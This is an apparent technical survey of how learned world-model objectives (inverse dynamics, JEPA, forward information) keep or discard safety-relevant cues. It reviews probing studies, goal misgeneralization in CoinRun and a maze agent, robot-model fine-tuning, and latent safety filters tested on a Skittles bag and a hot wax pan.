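*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that AC-State can still merge states that the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that looking $D$ steps ahead is enough, where $D$ is the number of steps sufficient to get from any endogenous state to any other. Levine and colleagues constructed a four-state example with $D=3$ in which AC-State has to look four steps ahead, and proved that the number of steps needed can grow to roughly $D^2$. If the dynamics are periodic, so that the agent can return to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps, there may be no horizon long enough. They fixed the method by also training a model to predict the next latent from the current latent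 and action.

None of these repairs stops the encoder from discarding exogenous features, and whether that is safe depends on what counts as exogenous. Lamb and colleagues define exogenous features as things that can never interact with the agent. An obstacle that blocks the arm is therefore part of the state to keep, even if the arm can't move it. But an encoder learns from recorded interactions, so it can also discard things that didn't interact with the agent in training but could later. The spill under the floor mats had no effect on the robot's movement, so AC-State would discard it along with the ducks. Similarly, a person in the background of the park is irrelevant to the agent's movement until she steps onto the path.

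The guarantees don't extend to such cases. Lamb and colleagues say that their latent is sufficient for optimal behaviour if the reward does not depend on the exogenous part. They also assume that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other, and they acknowledge that this rules out unsafe environments and irreversible changes such as damage to the robot.

### Latent self-prediction

In latent self-prediction, a network $P$ predicts the next latent, so it never has to produce an image. The best-known form is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), with a loss such as

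$$\|P(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first term alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every observation the same latent and the prediction is always right. The second term prevents this collapse by requiring the latents to be spread out.

Rakelly and colleagues analysed a related quantity that they call forward information,

$$I(Z';Z,A)=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z,A),$$

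where $Z$ and $A$ are the current latent and action, $Z'$ is the next latent, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The first term on the right favours latents that vary, and the second favours latents that the agent can predict. They proved that an encoder that maximises forward information keeps enough to represent the optimal action values for any reward that depends on the state, provided the data reach every state. Leaving the action out of the formula breaks the guarantee. They showed this by replacing the paddle with a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single random action determined whether the gripper was open at the next step, so the current state said nothing about the next gripper position, and predictions of the gripper from the latent were about as good as chance.

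A small calculation gives an idea of which hazards forward information protects. Suppose a warning light is on half of the time, is independent of everything else, and keeps its current value from one latent to the next with probability $p$. Including the light in the latent adds one bit to the first entropy and

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits to the second, so the objective rises by $1-h(p)$. This is 0.92 bits for $p=0.99$, 0.53 for $p=0.9$ and nothing for $p=0.5$. A hob that stays hot for minutes is very predictable from one camera frame to the next, so forward information favours keeping its light even if the heat never mattered in training. The delivery robot's spills are another matter if it computes one latent per trip and spills occur independently from trip to trip. Yesterday's floor then gives no information about today's, and the objective is indifferent to the spill.

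A JEPA loss gives a weaker guarantee than forward information that a representation keeps predictable details. Forward information rises with every additional predictable bit, but the JEPA regulariser only requires the latents to be spread out, whatever causes the spread. If a predictable background already spreads them out, also encoding the warning light may not lower the loss.

### A cue the agent needs but cannot control

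*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) compared these objectives using the same encoder architecture. Each observation in the main environment is a 12-by-12-pixel greyscale image. The background is a wave pattern that moves in a fixed, predictable way. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner encodes a single bit, the feature under study.

The experiment independently varies whether the bit is controllable, meaning that the agent's action determines how it changes, and whether it is relevant, meaning that the agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches it. An irrelevant bit has no effect on the reward. An exogenous bit changes regardless of what the agent does, and a further setting fixes the probability that it stays the same at the next step. Pendharkar set this probability to 0.5 in the main tests, so each new value of an exogenous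 bit was random and independent of the last, even when the reward depended on it.

After training, linear probes were used to predict the bit from the frozen latents. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
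| Self-prediction (JEPA) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA that receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with an inverse-dynamics term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column shows results for a cue that the agent needs but can't influence. Reconstruction kept the cue, along with everything else. Self-prediction lost it with or without the action, and a separate run of plain JEPA confirmed this with a score of 0.51. Adding reward labels restored it completely. The latents that lacked the cue still varied along about 40 independent directions, which evidently described the background, so they had not collapsed.

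The inverse dynamics score of 0.67 is an average over three seeds, one of which reached 1.00 while the other two stayed near chance. In the data for the informative actions row, the agent mostly chose the action that matched the relevant exogenous bit, so its actions revealed the bit. With random actions, inverse dynamics scored 0.52 on that bit. This suggests that recordings of a skilled operator avoiding a hot hob could make an encoder keep information about the hob's light, while recordings of random movement would not.

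Pendharkar attributes the failure of self-prediction to unpredictability, and results from a second environment support this. The probe on the JEPA latent reached 1.00 there when the bit never changed, but only 0.61 when it was a coin flip. But unpredictability can't be the whole explanation, because in the main environment the JEPA that received the action had enough information to predict the controllable bit and still scored 0.51. That fits the weakness of the regulariser described above, since the moving background was already varied and predictable enough to satisfy the loss.

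Making the latent larger didn't solve the problem either. Between 16 and 1,024 dimensions, accuracy for self-prediction rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. The version with reward labels stayed at 1.00 up to 512 dimensions and fell to 0.91 at 1,024, a drop that Pendharkar attributes to too little training for a latent of that size.

The result is consistent with Rakelly and colleagues' proof that forward information suffices, because the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, the outcome of an action has to appear in the next state, and predicting it requires the cue. Pendharkar's reward depends on whether the action matches the bit, which the next image doesn't show. By the same reasoning, a predictive objective is more likely to keep the hob's light if the robot has seen bowls melt, because the light then helps to predict what the bowl will look like.

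Few transitions need reward labels in this setting. The probe's accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1% of transitions, 0.77 with 2%, and 1.00 with 5%. Pendharkar counts 2% as enough because it passes a threshold of 0.75, but a safety cue is hardly reliable if a probe misreads it almost a quarter of the time. The bit also takes each value half of the time and determines the best action at every step, whereas real hazards are rarer. Labeling 2% of the 20,000 training transitions used here gives 400 labels, and a hazard present in one out of 1,000 transitions would on average appear in fewer than one of those 400.

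A more basic limit in novel situations is that reward labels help only with hazards that have already reduced the agent's reward, so a hazard that was harmless in training is treated as a distractor. The labels restored the exogenous bit when it affected the reward and left it at 0.52 when it didn't. Pendharkar did not test a feature that becomes relevant only after training, but the result for the irrelevant bit suggests that labels would not restore such a feature either. The spill on the matted floor was also irrelevant to the reward during training, so additional labels would not have helped.

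These results come from small synthetic images. Pendharkar tested no robots or large pretrained models, and makes no claim about how often natural data contain such features. The patch was also easy for a reconstruction objective to preserve, because it covered 6% of the image, about 28 times the share of the indicator light in the earlier example. The experiment shows that the objective alone can determine whether a clearly visible cue reaches the latent.

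### Unstable modes

The features an agent does control are not safe under self-prediction either, and for some of them a loss is dangerous even when nothing about the environment changes. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study systems that fall over without constant correction, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Their theory covers linear systems,

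$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Ba_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state as a vector, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state changes by itself and through actions. A mode is a direction $v$ with $Av=\lambda v$, so that each step multiplies a deviation along $v$ by $\lambda$. If $|\lambda|>1$, the deviation grows and the mode is unstable. In one of their examples $\lambda=1.25$, and a deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.87 after 20 steps.

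Write $F$ for the linear map from the state to the latent. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that acts only on latents can stabilise the system if and only if no mode with $|\lambda|\ge 1$ is invisible in the latent, meaning that there is no nonzero $v$ with

$$Av=\lambda v,\qquad Fv=0,\qquad |\lambda|\ge 1.$$

The condition is necessary because two starting states that differ by such a $v$ have identical latents, so the controller chooses the same action for both. The difference between the states becomes $\lambda v$, which doesn't show in the latents either, so the controller keeps choosing the same actions while the difference grows to $\lambda^t v$. At least one of the two states must therefore fail to settle. Conversely, if every such mode is detectable and the actions can stabilise the system, the controller can estimate the state from the history of latents and correct it.

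The standard JEPA loss doesn't enforce this condition. In the paper's construction, the stable coordinates evolve independently of the unstable ones, so an encoder that keeps only the stable coordinates can predict its next latent perfectly. If it also rescales them to match the regulariser's bell-shaped target distribution, both terms of the loss reach their minimum even though every unstable mode is missing. This proves that such solutions exist for some systems and data, but not that training will find them. Realistic data could make them more likely, because a policy that avoids failure spends most of its time close to balance, and the data then contain little variation along the unstable directions.

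As a remedy, the paper adds a form of inverse dynamics. A network receives the latents at the start and end of a window of $H$ steps and reconstructs all the actions in between:

$$\frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big\|\hat a_{t+k}-a_{t+k}\big\|^2.$$

With a fixed starting state, only the actions can change the final latent in this linear system. If the network recovers sufficiently varied actions exactly, two different action sequences can't lead to the same latent. The encoder therefore keeps every direction that actions can reach within $H$ steps, including any unstable mode among them. A longer window makes the unstable modes easier to pick out, because the effects of actions along them keep growing. But the guarantee requires perfect reconstruction, which is impossible if the window contains more action values than the latent has dimensions. In their experiments, Toso and colleagues use the reconstruction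 term as a soft penalty and don't expect the error to reach zero.

On a simulated cart and pole, a standard feedback controller was computed from the learned latent dynamics, linearised around the balance point. It succeeded in none of ten trials when the dynamics were learned with the standard loss, and in all ten with action reconstruction. In a walking simulation, a planner covered 9.15 metres on average with action reconstruction and less than a metre with the standard loss. It covered 14.43 metres when it planned with the true simulator.

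The cart-pole result is weaker evidence of lost information than it looks. Two other planners, which search for short action sequences and keep replanning, succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with the standard loss, so the latents must have contained enough information about the pole to balance it. The controller that failed relied on an accurate linear model near the balance point. The encoder also received the pole's angle and speed as numbers, alongside the images. The paper lists a single random seed.

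An encoder trained to reconstruct actions can discard hazards that the agent's actions don't affect. For example, the linear system could include a variable $h_t$ for the heat of the hob, with $h_{t+1}=\rho h_t$. No action changes $h$, so every direction that actions can reach has a zero in that coordinate, and an encoder can drop $h$ and still reconstruct the actions exactly. The theorem about stabilisation doesn't rule out this loss either. If $|\rho|<1$, the hob cools by itself, so its heat is a stable mode that a controller may ignore, even though a bowl can melt before the hob cools. If $|\rho|\ge1$, no action can stabilise the system, and the paper's assumptions exclude this case.

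The outcome differs if the exogenous variable physically affects the robot's motion. A gust of wind that moves a drone changes the final latent, so a network with information about the gust can infer the drone's actions more accurately. Action reconstruction therefore encourages the encoder to keep that information, just as AC-State keeps information about an obstacle that blocks the arm. The heat of a hob doesn't move the arm, so action reconstruction doesn't encourage the encoder to keep information about it.

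### The objectives side by side

For novel situations, it is useful to group exogenous features by what they altered in training. Some altered the effects of the agent's actions, some altered only the reward, and some altered neither. Wallpaper and dormant hazards both belong to the last group, so they share a column in the table below. In the table, "discards" means that the objective favours removing the feature, and "may drop" means that the objective does not require keeping it, so it may survive by chance.

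| Objective | Controllable (the arm's position) | Exogenous, alters the effects of actions (an obstacle) | Exogenous, alters only the reward (a traffic light) | Exogenous, no effect in training (wallpaper, a spill under mats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | keeps if it changes enough pixels | keeps if it changes enough pixels | keeps if it changes enough pixels | keeps if it changes enough pixels |
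| Reward or value prediction | keeps if it changes the predicted reward or return | keeps if it changes the predicted reward or return | keeps | may drop |
| One-step inverse dynamics | keeps in part, can merge distant positions | keeps as far as it helps to identify the action | may drop, unless the recorded actions respond to it | may drop |
| Multi-step inverse dynamics with a bottleneck | keeps, with a long enough horizon and a forward model | keeps | discards | discards |
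| Forward information | keeps if predictable | keeps if its effects are predictable | keeps if it, or its effect on later states, is predictable | keeps if predictable |
| JEPA | may drop, including unstable modes | may drop | may drop | may drop |
| JEPA with action reconstruction | keeps what actions can reach within the window | favours keeping it, without a guarantee | may drop | may drop |
| JEPA with reward labels | keeps if it changes the reward | keeps if it changes the reward | keeps | may drop |

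## Do trained networks really discard such information, or only fail to use it?

Several entries in the table above are "may drop", so a trained network could still keep that information. The theory describes minimal representations, which keep only what the objective needs, but trained networks rarely learn them. Ordinary training doesn't penalize keeping extra information, usually stops short of the optimum, and starts from random weights that already pass on much of the input. An agent that ignores a hazard may therefore still encode it in its latent representation.

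### Cues that survive in image classifiers

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen tested what happens to features that a task does not need. They generated images that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard image networks to classify the images by one of these features while the other two varied independently. They then trained linear probes to predict each feature from the networks' upper layers. Even when the networks were untrained, the probes predicted all three features better than chance. Training the networks made the target feature easier to predict and the other two harder, though the probes still predicted those two better than chance.

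When shape and colour always went together, so that either one predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour. In some layers of one network, shape was harder to read after training than before.

In a further experiment, the loss was more complete. A small network received 32 binary inputs. Half encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard one, which requires a nonlinear combination of inputs. The network relied on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet a probe could recover a single input with about 80% accuracy, even from the half that the task did not need.

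A network may therefore retain the facts that make up a hazard, but too inaccurately to combine them reliably. Suppose the kitchen robot can tell from its latent whether a bowl is plastic and whether the hob is hot, each with 80% accuracy and with independent errors. It would then recognise both facts in only $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the dangerous cases.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that much more of the information survives. In one of their tests, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the birds have been pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training pictures, the background usually matches the type of bird. The table shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst, out of four, and then on the type of bird it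 classifies worst when the background is plain grey.

| Training images in which background matches bird | Worst accuracy, water or land background | Worst accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, and it did badly on such images. But it classified the same birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned features for the bird, but the features for the background outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small set of images in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. For networks trained on the standard 95% version, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. The same method raised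 it from 46.9% to 88.3% on a hair colour classification test, where networks tend to rely on gender.

Pretraining on a large collection of photographs had probably already given these networks features for birds, which was an advantage. Results without pretraining are more mixed. In another test, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half showed something harder to classify. In training, both halves always agreed with the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst combination of top and bottom. A probe could still identify the bottom half if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit agreed with the label in only 99% of the images, a probe could identify even the car or truck, almost as accurately as a network trained on those photographs alone. According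 to Kirichenko and colleagues, a later study by Izmailov and colleagues found that features from ordinary training compete well with those from specialised methods.

In all these tests, however, the surviving cue predicted the label during training. Even though the bird was redundant, training therefore favoured learning it. The spill under the floor mats predicted nothing. It is most like the unneeded colour or texture in Hermann and Lampinen's images, which training partly suppressed. The survival of redundant cues is therefore weak evidence that networks keep information about hazards that had no bearing on the task during training.

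### Agents that learn what to ignore

Both of these papers study classifiers, which learn from a correct answer for every image. Reward is a sparser signal. *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) tested what agents learn to ignore when they are trained on reward. The study added 40 irrelevant numbers to each observation in 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming. Half of the numbers were random noise, and the other half depended on the agent's actions but did not affect the reward or the relevant variables.

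Agents with ordinary networks did consistently worse than agents that received only the relevant variables. This supports the objection, since ordinary training evidently did not remove the influence of the irrelevant numbers. Senapati and Hanna then multiplied each input $x_i$ by a learned gate,

$$\tilde x_i=\sigma(\theta_i)\,x_i,\qquad \sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

Each $\theta_i$ starts at zero, so every gate starts at 0.5, and only the reinforcement learning loss changes these values. The gates closed much of the gap. On a reaching task, all but two of them moved close to 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the gate values stayed farther from 0 and 1 but were still higher for relevant inputs than for irrelevant ones. Reward alone can therefore lead an agent to suppress variables if the architecture makes suppression easy.

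A gate near zero doesn't delete its input, because the next layer could scale it up again, but relearning to use the input may be slow. In Senapati and Hanna's equations for a linear model, the gate scales both the update to an input's weight and that weight's effect on the output, so the input's influence changes in proportion to the gate's square. Under plain gradient descent, this change is 2,500 times slower at a gate of 0.01 than at the starting value of 0.5. Optimisers that rescale each update would narrow the difference. The 40 added variables never became relevant, so the experiments don't show how an agent would recover if one did.

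### The coin and the cheese

The best-known case of an agent that ignores the right cue comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs from the left past obstacles and enemies to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still played competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward. The reward was correct, since only the coin gave any, but during training the agents earned just as much by running to the right.

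Had the network lost the coin, or did it contain the coin and not use it? The results so far don't decide this:

- The agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, which hints that they noticed it. But *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, measured an advantage of only 3.63 percentage points over its own baseline, and points out that the trained agent may simply be better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.
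- The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This shows that the critic's output doesn't depend on the coin, but the output is the last step of the computation and earlier layers may contain more.
- The critic and the policy relied on different cues. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A cue that is missing from one output can therefore still affect another.
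- Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But these agents had varied coins in training, so their success doesn't tell us what the original agents' networks contained.

A direct test would be to freeze a misgeneralising agent, probe its layers for information about the coin, and then retrain only the last layer of the policy on levels with randomly placed coins. Langosco and colleagues do neither in their main experiments. Their CoinRun results are good evidence that a competent agent can follow the wrong cue, but poor evidence that its encoder discarded information about the coin.

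Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) in a layer halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position.

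They then tested whether the policy used these channels. Copying the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This network had kept the cue and used it, but did not always follow it. However, the cheese had moved around within its corner during training, so its exact position had always affected the reward, whereas the coin in CoinRun was always beside the end wall.

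Behaviour can also show that a network kept a cue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested 108 such agents on pairs of objects in 276 kinds of environment. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when those features no longer brought a reward. An agent can prefer a feature only if information about it reaches the policy, so later training had not erased that information.

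Brown and Young also found that old cues can block new ones. When the two objects had a feature in common, agents valued the second object's new feature much less than otherwise. Choices between objects can't show whether the network failed to encode the new feature or encoded it but gave it little weight.

### Robot models that lose features during fine-tuning

Stronger evidence of loss comes from vision-language-action models. Designers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further to control a robot. They hope the robot will inherit the model's general knowledge. Since the network starts with rich features, researchers can measure any loss by comparing it before and after the further training.

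*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) did this for OpenVLA, a widely used open-source robot model, and PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model it is built on. In the simulated test, several boards show different symbols. PrismaticVLM has to answer whether it sees a named board and where the board is, while OpenVLA has to put a carrot on that board. The carrot is placed where it is easy to grasp, so that failures reflect understanding rather than dexterity. The table's last column gives results for a remedy described below.

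| Symbol on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Weather icon | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

OpenVLA did as well as its parent model on colour and much worse on most signs and icons. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the model loses knowledge about things absent from robot training data, but keeps its knowledge of colour because colour is useful for handling objects. One would expect this pattern if task-focused training removes whatever the task doesn't need. This matters for safety because a robot in a new building may have to obey a sign that never appeared in its training.

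These scores don't separate lost cues from unused ones, though. One model answers questions and the other moves an arm, so OpenVLA may still represent a traffic sign without connecting it to an action. Linear probes are a more direct test, and they show a smaller loss. Kachaev and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise 100 categories of photographs from OpenVLA's frozen visual features. Accuracy was 79.88% before they fine-tuned the model on 1,400 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task and 77.48% afterwards. This comparison leaves out anything lost in the earlier training that turned PrismaticVLM into OpenVLA.

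For that earlier step, the evidence about the features themselves is a two-dimensional plot of internal vectors for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife". The vectors for each word form a separate cluster in PrismaticVLM, but the clusters overlap in OpenVLA. The plot is suggestive at best, because two dimensions can hide differences that exist in the full set.

The remedy, called alignment, adds a term to the loss that keeps the policy's middle layers close to the features of a separate, frozen vision model. Alignment raised the probe's accuracy to 82.13%, above the starting point. It also improved success in 12 of 13 unfamiliar conditions, including from 0.74 to 0.83 with reworded instructions and from 0.55 to 0.67 with strong changes of texture. This suggests that degraded features had caused some of the failures. But the vision model also adds its own knowledge, and alignment did little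 for traffic signs, arrows and weather icons.

Two further results help locate the damage. Freezing the visual encoder during fine-tuning reduced success to 5% or less in every condition. Kachaev and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed features and the rest of the policy, which kept changing. Aligning the middle layers, which combine the image with the instruction, worked better than aligning the visual encoder (0.61 against 0.55 on average for new objects and instructions). A cue can therefore pass through the visual encoder intact but fade in later layers, so a probe has to test the layer the policy uses to make its decision.

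### What a probe can settle

Even a successful probe in the right place doesn't show that the policy uses the cue. The network that misjudged waterbirds on land, for example, had good features for birds. To show that a policy uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue inside the network and see whether behaviour changes, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

Importance maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, but they may not show which of those parts an agent depends on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined agents that play Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The maps marked the ball and both paddles as important. But during play, the height of the opponent's paddle had a 99.6% correlation with the height of the ball, and the agents could no longer return the ball once that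 paddle was hidden.

A probe may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what training preserved:

- A flexible probe with enough labelled examples can work out the feature itself from raw information that the network merely passes along. Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks provide a useful comparison. In pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another, a probe on random weights identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing. Only accuracy above such a baseline says anything about training.
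- A probe can pick up a correlated feature. A probe for spills may in fact detect rainy weather, for example, which a test set with half the spills on dry days would expose.

A failed linear probe doesn't show that a network has discarded a cue, because the network may encode it nonlinearly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to decode the contents of each cell from language models navigating grids. On 11-by-11 grids, linear probes reached 39.1% accuracy, while probes with a small neural network reached 75.7%. Pendharkar's near-chance scores for self-prediction also came from linear probes, so they are inconclusive too. The evidence of loss is stronger for Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature, because nonlinear probes also failed to decode it.

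One way to address these difficulties is to match the probe to the part of the agent that will use the latent. If a designer plans to retrain only a linear last layer, a linear probe tests almost exactly what that layer could extract. If the whole policy network can change, a probe of similar size is a fairer test.

### Retrain the policy or change the encoder

The combination of results indicates which repair to try first.

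| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Likely state of the cue | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | easy to read, perhaps unused | retrain the policy's last layer |
| fails | succeeds | present, but harder to extract | retrain the whole policy |
| fails | fails | dropped or never sensed | check the raw observation, then change the encoder or the sensor |

Retraining a last layer takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues did it in minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images. But it needs examples in which the misleading correlation breaks, which for a robot means recordings of the hazard under the new conditions. It can also achieve much less than training the whole network. Standard image networks tend to judge objects by texture, and in one test a network followed shape in only 21.4% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. Training a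 new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

A readable cue may also be too unreliable for a strict safety constraint. Suppose the delivery robot is on the bare floor, with a spill on one trip in ten, and its latent indicates whether there is a spill with 94% accuracy, both when there is one and when there isn't. A retrained policy that avoids corridor A whenever it detects a spill would have an average penalty of about 2.33 per trip, much closer to the 2.10 of a robot that always sees the spill than to the 3.00 of the best policy that never does. But because it misses 6% of the spills, it would still fall about 1.8 times in every 1,000 trips, which would violate a constraint that forbids falls.

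When designers can't tell whether a cue is lost or unused, they can retrain the encoder and policy together and change how much each training situation counts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the agent's worst expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, over all training environments. This gives full weight to a rare environment in which the right and wrong cues favour different actions, whereas an average would not. The paper proves that an agent can misgeneralise when it approximately maximises average return but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires. The guarantee covers only the environments that training can generate.

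## What happened when robots acted on latents that lacked a safety cue?

A safety filter is supposed to catch a policy's mistakes. A latent safety filter gets its information from a learned latent, so it can't use a cue that the latent lacks. Researchers have run such filters on a real robot arm, where the camera never recorded the cue, and in a simulated maze, where the images clearly showed the cue but the encoder dropped it.

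### How a latent safety filter works

Safety filters traditionally need equations for the robot's movement and a hand-written description of failure, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for failures that are hard to describe this way. The paper's main example is a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

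To build a world model, they first recorded 1,300 attempts at handling the bag: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled sweets. A pretrained vision network turned the camera images into latents, and a second network learned to predict the next latent from the three most recent ones and the robot's actions.

The researchers then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a failure classifier, a small network $\ell(z)$, to output a negative number for failure latents and a positive number for all others.

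The classifier recognises a spill only after it has happened, when it is too late to act. The filter therefore needs a safety value $V(z)$, which is negative if the robot will end in failure whatever it does from now on. It satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. A latent is thus only as safe as the worst moment on the best path that leads on from it.

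Take three latents for the bag: at rest on the table ($\ell=1$), just after a sharp pull, with the sweets sliding towards the opening ($\ell=0.6$), and spilled ($\ell=-1$). Suppose that every action after the sharp pull leads to a spill, that a spill is permanent, and that a bag at rest can stay at rest. The pulled bag then has the value $\min\{0.6,-1\}=-1$, although nothing has fallen out yet. For the bag at rest, any value between $-1$ and 1 satisfies the equation. Nakamura and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a discount $\gamma$ below 1:

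$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the only solution is 1 for the bag at rest, $-0.84$ for the pulled bag and $-1$ for the spill. Real latents have hundreds of entries, so the researchers approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, which required no further spills on the real robot.

The same calculation gives the fallback action, the one that leads to the highest safety value. Before each movement, the filter predicts the next latent under the policy's proposed action. If that latent's safety value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real arm, to leave room for errors), the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

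On the real arm, a policy that had learned to grasp the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, losing a single sweet in 3 of those. The filter did not interfere with a policy that already handled the bag well. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth, both new to it.

It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised these as similar bags but that the learned dynamics did not carry over to the stiffer material. The test can't show whether the latent contained any sign of the stiffness. They also point out that even a perfectly computed safety value gives assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

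Gaps in the world model's training data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulation where a car had to avoid an obstacle, the researchers could compute exactly which states were safe. A filter that worked from images misclassified only 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The researchers then trained a world model on data without any right turns, and the resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

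### Heat that the camera cannot see

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) asked what such a filter does when the camera doesn't show the danger. Their project includes the simulated vehicle from the first section, which looks burnt in colour images only once it is off the hot plate. The fallback policy trained on those images therefore keeps the vehicle on the plate, where it still burns but the images don't show it.

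The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The safe response was to lift the pan before the wax overheated. They used colour and thermal cameras to record 180 trajectories in which a person moved the pan up and down. A trajectory counted as a failure once the thermal image showed the wax averaging about 77°C. They trained three filters and ran each one 20 times.

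| Camera images available to the filter | Images that the world model learned to reconstruct | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | Thermal reading when the filter intervened (failure at 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| colour and thermal | colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| colour | colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

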